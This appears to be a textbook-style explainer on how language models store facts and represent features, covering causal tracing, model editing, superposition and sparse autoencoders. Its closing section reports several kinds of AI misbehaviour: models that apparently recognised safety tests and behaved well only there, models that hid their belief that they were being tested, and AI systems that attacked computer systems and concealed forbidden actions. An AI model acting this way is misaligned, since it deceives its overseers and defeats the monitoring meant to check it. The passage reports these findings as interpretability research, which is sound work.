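An earlier method, causal tracing, uses patching to locate where in a model a fact becomes available. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues ran each prompt three times. The first run, the clean run, was normal. In the second, the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so the model could no longer identify it. In the third, they added the same noise but restored one internal value from the clean run.

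In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), adding noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some MLP outputs raised it to 0.462, that would recover half of the lost probability: (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 regained 8.7 points. Near that point, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs regained only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts while it processes the end of the subject's name.

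To test this, they changed the weights of one layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats W↓ as a table that takes a key k, the neuron values at the subject's last token, and returns a value. First it searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer. In its simplest form, the edit is then

W_new = W↓ + (v − W↓k) kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. In chapter 7's example, only one neuron is active, so the edit would replace its "basketball" column with the new output. In a real model, the edit changes the columns of many neurons. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit the damage to other facts.

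On a test set of deliberately false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect, the right answer was still more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%. ROME changes a fact in one direction only, so changing which landmark the model names when prompted with Seattle requires a separate edit.

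Hase and colleagues showed that successfully editing a fact in a layer isn't strong evidence that the fact was stored there. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they compared how strongly tracing linked a fact to a layer with how well ROME worked there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well in nearly every layer they tried, even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

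The residual stream makes this less surprising. Because layers add their outputs to it, a changed layer can write "baseball" strongly enough to outweigh the "basketball" that another layer still supplies. The finding means a successful edit doesn't confirm where a model stores a fact, but it doesn't refute the tracing results, which measure something different.

### Known and unknown names in Claude

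Neurons are hard to interpret, so Anthropic's researchers looked for better units. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how the active features affect each other and the answer, and tested the graphs by changing features in the original model.

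They applied the method to "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in a small 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. Two largely separate paths led to the answer. One started from "plays" and "sport" and favoured sports in general, and the other started from the name and favoured basketball. Suppressing either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path. This fits the finding in *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) that several independent mechanisms contribute additively to the right answer.

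One early feature identified the token pair "Michael Jordan", much as chapter 7's neuron does. But it belonged to a mixed group that also included features for other celebrities and one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy". It was also a feature of the second network, so it isn't necessarily a neuron in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, answers for Michael Jordan but responds that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, an unknown name. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known people and known answers suppress it. When the researchers activated these features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the known-answer features for Jordan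 sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

The same mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A model can therefore recognise a name without being able to recall the fact, but the single gate in chapter 7 doesn't separate recognition from recall.

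The account of known and unknown names is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

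### Several layers and more than one route

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) makes it harder to say that a fact is in any one place. The researchers looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can recall a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the values at the name in some layers with values from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it didn't need Merkel's information in those layers.

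They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models with 8 billion parameters. The shortest route they found averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA 3.1 and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the embedding as one step. It skipped at least one layer in 33% of LLaMA's cases and 79% of Qwen's. In more than 80% of cases in both models, a second, usually deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. It is unclear whether the models use these alternatives when nobody interferes.

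Hochman and colleagues call the common view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They also offer an explanation for Hase and colleagues' result. If recall requires several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, even one that doesn't store the fact.

MLP layers may not always store the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to memorise random pairings of subjects and attributes. The facts ended up in the subjects' embeddings, and the MLP only selected the attribute that the prompt asked for. With suitable new embeddings, the same MLP worked for new pairings without further training. Storage in embeddings can't fully explain how a model recalls facts about Michael Jordan, since both tokens of his name also appear in other people's names, but the experiment shows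 that an MLP can be essential for recall without storing the facts.

### Gated layers, experts and lookup tables

The MLP layers in LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3 also differ from the one in chapter 7. They are gated, which means that each neuron has two rows, g and u, and multiplies their results:

neuron value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, with SiLU(1) ≈ 0.73 and SiLU(0) = 0. If g is the Michael direction and u the Jordan direction, Michael Jordan gives 0.73 × 1 = 0.73, while Michael Phelps gives 0.73 × 0 = 0 and Alexis Jordan gives 0 × 1 = 0. The multiplication acts as an AND gate without a bias.

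Gated neurons are also not bound by the parallelogram constraint. With rows g = Michael − Tim and u = Jordan − Duncan, the neuron's value is positive for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but negative for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Each neuron still writes its column to the residual stream, but a negative value subtracts the column, so a researcher has to check both rows and the value's sign to know what the neuron does.

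Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that most frontier models also use mixture-of-experts layers. These replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Only the selected experts produce output, so explaining how the model recalls a fact also requires explaining why the router selected them.

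Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used patching to test whether individual experts matter for factual recall. In one layer of a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's average effect. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. There, the expert they singled out helped less than the others active in its layer, but the pair the router chose did better than other pairs. They patched only the last token of the prompt, so the results don't show where either model stores the fact.

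The effect of removing experts also varies between models. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measures recall of capital cities on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Removing the ten experts most used for this task lowered Qwen 1.5-MoE's score from 0.71 to 0.40, but Mixtral's only from 1.0 to 0.93.

Engram, a more recent module by Cheng and colleagues, moves part of the lookup out of the MLP layers. They argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on rebuilding a fixed table of names and phrases. Engram uses the last few tokens to find vectors in a large learned table. A gate compares the result with the residual stream, scales it down if it doesn't fit the context, and adds it to the stream. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, using the same amount of compute, by 3.4 points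 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The larger gain on reasoning fits the argument that the table frees early layers for other work.

Released models now use this design. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as having a similar table. In such models, the table can directly recognise "Michael" followed by "Jordan", a task that chapter 7 assigns to a neuron.

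## How superposition fits more features than dimensions, and how well the idea holds up

Chapter 7 ends with a possible reason why single neurons seldom have a clear meaning. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, so it could represent at most 12,288 features if each needed a direction perpendicular to all the others. But Sanderson and Sun argue that if the model can tolerate a little overlap, with angles anywhere between 85 and 95 degrees, it has room for vastly more. The same reasoning applies to the 49,152 neuron values in an MLP layer, where a feature could be a combination of many neurons and each neuron could take part in many features.

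### How many directions fit

For two directions of length one, an angle of 85 degrees means a dot product of cos 85° ≈ 0.087. In n dimensions, two random directions rarely have a dot product larger than ε in size:

P(|a · b| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−nε²/2)

With n = 12,288 and ε = 0.087, the probability that a given pair of random directions is too close is at most about 1 in 10²⁰. N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair is too close is at most N²e^(−nε²/2). This bound stays below one up to N = e^(nε²/4), which is about 14 billion. For one billion random directions, it is about 0.5%.

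Choosing directions carefully lets you fit far more of them. Each chosen direction rules out at most about 1 in 10²⁰ of all possible directions, so you can keep adding new ones until there are about 9 × 10¹⁹. Because n is in the exponent, multiplying the number of dimensions by ten raises this total roughly to its tenth power. Sanderson and Sun attribute the exponential growth to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping many points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

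They also quote estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder, which these two calculations make it possible to check:

| Dimensions | Random choice | Careful choice | Yoder's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | well over 4 × 10¹⁰, likely over 10¹⁷ |
| 116,000 | 5 × 10⁹⁵ | 10¹⁹¹ | well over 10¹⁰⁰, likely over 10¹⁶⁰ |

The figures for careful choice are guaranteed minimums, so even Yoder's higher estimates are safe. His derivation is weaker. In a Hacker News discussion of his article, *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, one commenter objected that it ignores the mathematics of spherical codes, which deals with exactly this packing problem. The commenter also found the labels on a graph inconsistent, and on one reading of them, Yoder measured two vectors in 30,000 dimensions and extrapolated to 10²⁰⁰ vectors in about 12,000. Another commenter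 thought he overestimated how much error a model could tolerate, since it must also keep related concepts in the right order of similarity.

### The error in the video's demonstration

In the video, Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran a program that nudged them towards being perpendicular. Afterwards, the plot seemed to show every angle between 89 and 91 degrees. The written lesson includes his correction. Some pairs had ended up with dot products near 1 or −1, at the far edges of the plot where they were easy to miss, and his cost function hardly penalised them. (The correction speaks of 100,000 vectors, but the demonstration had 10,000.)

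A standard result called the Welch bound shows that no program could have succeeded. If you add up the squared dot products of N vectors of length one in n dimensions, counting every ordered pair and each vector with itself, the total is at least N²/n. For the demonstration:

- The total is at least 10,000² / 100 = 1,000,000.
- Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, which accounts for 10,000 of that.
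- The other 990,000 must come from 99,990,000 ordered pairs, an average of 0.0099 per pair.

At least one pair must therefore have a dot product of √0.0099 ≈ 0.0995 or more in size, which puts it at least 5.7 degrees from perpendicular. In general:

largest |a · b| ≥ √((N − n) / (n(N − 1)))

If 100 vectors lie along each of 100 perpendicular axes, 99% of pairs are exactly perpendicular and the other 1% have dot products of 1 or −1. An arrangement like this may explain what went wrong, because it meets the minimum total and looks nearly perfect on a plot of angles.

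Solving the formula for N shows that 100 dimensions hold at most 103 vectors if all angles must be between 89 and 91 degrees, and at most 412 if they can be between 85 and 95. Yoder says the one-degree tolerance becomes interesting above 250,000 dimensions, about twenty times as many as GPT-3 has. Sanderson's general claim of exponential growth is right, but the growth is small without many dimensions or a looser tolerance.

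### Why sparse features can share dimensions

A model with room for billions of directions can't necessarily use them all at once, because active features can interfere with each other's readings. In the worst case, 12 active features might each have a dot product of 0.087 with the direction of a thirteenth. Together they would add 12 × 0.087 ≈ 1.04 to its reading, about as much as if the thirteenth feature were present. Random directions in 12,288 dimensions typically have dot products of only about 0.009, some positive and some negative, so 100 active features would produce noise of about 0.09, and 10,000 would produce about 0.9. The number of features active at the same time therefore matters most.

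Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of artificial features. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers and tries to recover it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger weight on features that the researchers made more important.

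In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. The network can give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. If only the first is active, at 0.6, then h = 0.6. The outputs before ReLU are 0.6 and −0.6, and ReLU turns the second into zero, so the network recovers both values exactly. Without ReLU, the second output would be wrong every time the first feature was active. If both are active at 0.6, they cancel out and both outputs are zero.

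The alternative is to keep one feature and always guess the average value of the other. For two equally important features, the average squared errors are:

| How often each feature is active | Keep one | Share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Sharing is about nine times better when features are rare because they seldom collide, and four times worse when they are always active.

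The trained networks behaved accordingly. With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without ReLU always kept the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when the features were always active, but as they became sparser it represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. Elhage and colleagues found that the networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, representing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. They also found that features formed regular shapes, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions.

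The toy model proves that superposition can occur in a trained network and shows when it is useful. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers built sparse, independent features into the data. They suspected that the shapes were partly specific to the toy model, and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

Anyone with a real model's weights can read its token embeddings and measure how much they overlap. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) compared all pairs of embeddings in dozens of open models and took the average cosine plus two standard deviations as each model's tolerance. One group, generally with larger vectors, had tolerances below 0.1, mostly around 0.09 or less, which is close to the 85 degrees in chapter 7. The other group had tolerances above 0.2, and the average pair was typically far from perpendicular. Most models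 in that second group use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The tolerance isn't a strict limit, since a few per cent of pairs exceed it. Guha also acknowledges that it is only a hypothesis that features inside a model follow the same pattern as embeddings.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Nobody can read a model's features off its weights in this way. If researchers already know which property interests them, they can train a linear probe. They collect texts with and without the property, for example French and English sentences, run the model on them, and save the residual stream at one layer. They then fit a direction w and a bias b so that

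p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

is close to 1 for French and close to 0 for English. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3, the vector (3, 4) gives 5 − 3 = 2 and a probability of 0.88, while (4, −3) gives −3 and 0.05. Texts that the probe hasn't seen show whether it works more generally.

A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can add the direction to the residual stream or subtract it, which is called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

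A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has the same structure as chapter 7's MLP layer, but its task is to reproduce its own input:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x′ = W₂f + b₂
loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The columns of W₂, each of length one, form a dictionary of directions that can have many times more entries than there are dimensions. The last term penalises activity, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry to guess what it stands for.

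The penalty also affects which features the dictionary contains. In the Michael Jordan example, separate entries for "Michael" and "Jordan" would each need a value of 1 to represent the vector M + J, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing along M + J would need a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the name is common enough in the data, the dictionary may therefore include a "Michael Jordan" entry even though the model represents the two names separately.

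Guha recounts that Anthropic researchers used the method in 2024 to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and could change the model's behaviour predictably by amplifying a feature. The number of features is less direct evidence of superposition than Guha suggests, because the researchers choose the size of the dictionary. The effect of amplifying a feature is better evidence that the model uses that feature's direction.

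The reconstructions also lose a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces one layer's residual stream, a language model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that this seemed true to him, though converting the loss in performance into computing power is difficult.

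Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that they had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this mostly turned out to be false. Attempts to make models unlearn information gave similarly poor results. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that autoencoders did worse than linear probes and steering at detecting or changing a known concept, but did well at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. They helped reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person, such as Michael Batkin.

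This division makes sense, since a probe learns from labelled examples of the concept in question, while an autoencoder's dictionary has to cover everything in the text. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this kind of comparison because interpretability methods carry extra burdens that simpler methods don't, so the work that survives is whatever scores best on a metric, not whatever explains the model. That is a fair defence of using autoencoders to learn how a model works, but not a reason to prefer them as detectors.

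### Circles, random vectors and clean neurons

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether some features need several dimensions. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

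Days of the week are an example. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be furthest apart, although Sunday comes right before Monday. On a circle, each day is 51.4 degrees from the next. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Saturday is at 257, and moving forward two days adds 103, which leads back to Monday. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute that two of the authors belong to, language models represent both days and months as circles and use them to do this kind of arithmetic. Superposition can still apply, with planes sharing space instead of lines, but the number of directions no longer equals the number of features.

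A shape alone is weak evidence, however. Two 2024 papers had reported that related concepts in language models are perpendicular and that categories such as animals form regular solids. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with random, untrained unembedding vectors and finds the same geometry. Both earlier papers first apply a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. After whitening, vectors in a high-dimensional space are expected to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and a few points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form the corners of a solid.

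Plots that show the days of the week in a circle call for the same caution. A researcher who is free to choose the map can send seven random vectors to seven points on a circle, in any order. The evidence that models calculate with these circles therefore matters more than the plots.

The most direct challenge to chapter 7 is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), which argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image model, InceptionV1, appeared to spread a car feature over dog neurons. On re-examination, no neuron in a later layer used that combination. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged.

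Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when their positive and negative values are counted separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now attributes most of the apparent mixing of meanings to neurons that expanded from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

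Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. The language model figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how much weak activity counts and what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings hold for models with unpublished designs. Still, chapter 7's statement that neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature now needs qualification.

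Even if every neuron in GPT-3 had one clear meaning, the residual stream would still have superposition. The model has 96 × 49,152 = 4,718,592 neurons, and each writes its own column to a stream with 12,288 dimensions, so most of those columns would have to overlap with others.

### From complete explanations to safety work

Sparse autoencoders were part of a larger hope that researchers could break a model into understandable parts and explain all of it. By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team no longer had this goal as its main focus. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda and colleagues are more cautious, writing that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, but that they can't rule out that it would work with more time and want some researchers to continue.

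The Google DeepMind team's main example of the alternative is a safety test at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple subtraction. The Google DeepMind team now wants researchers to show that their projects succeed on such measurable tasks, and to try prompting, steering and probes before more elaborate methods.

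Anthropic has also tried a different kind of autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that researchers can't trace a description back to a particular part of the activation.

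Lindsey (December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that the reasoning a model writes down is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.
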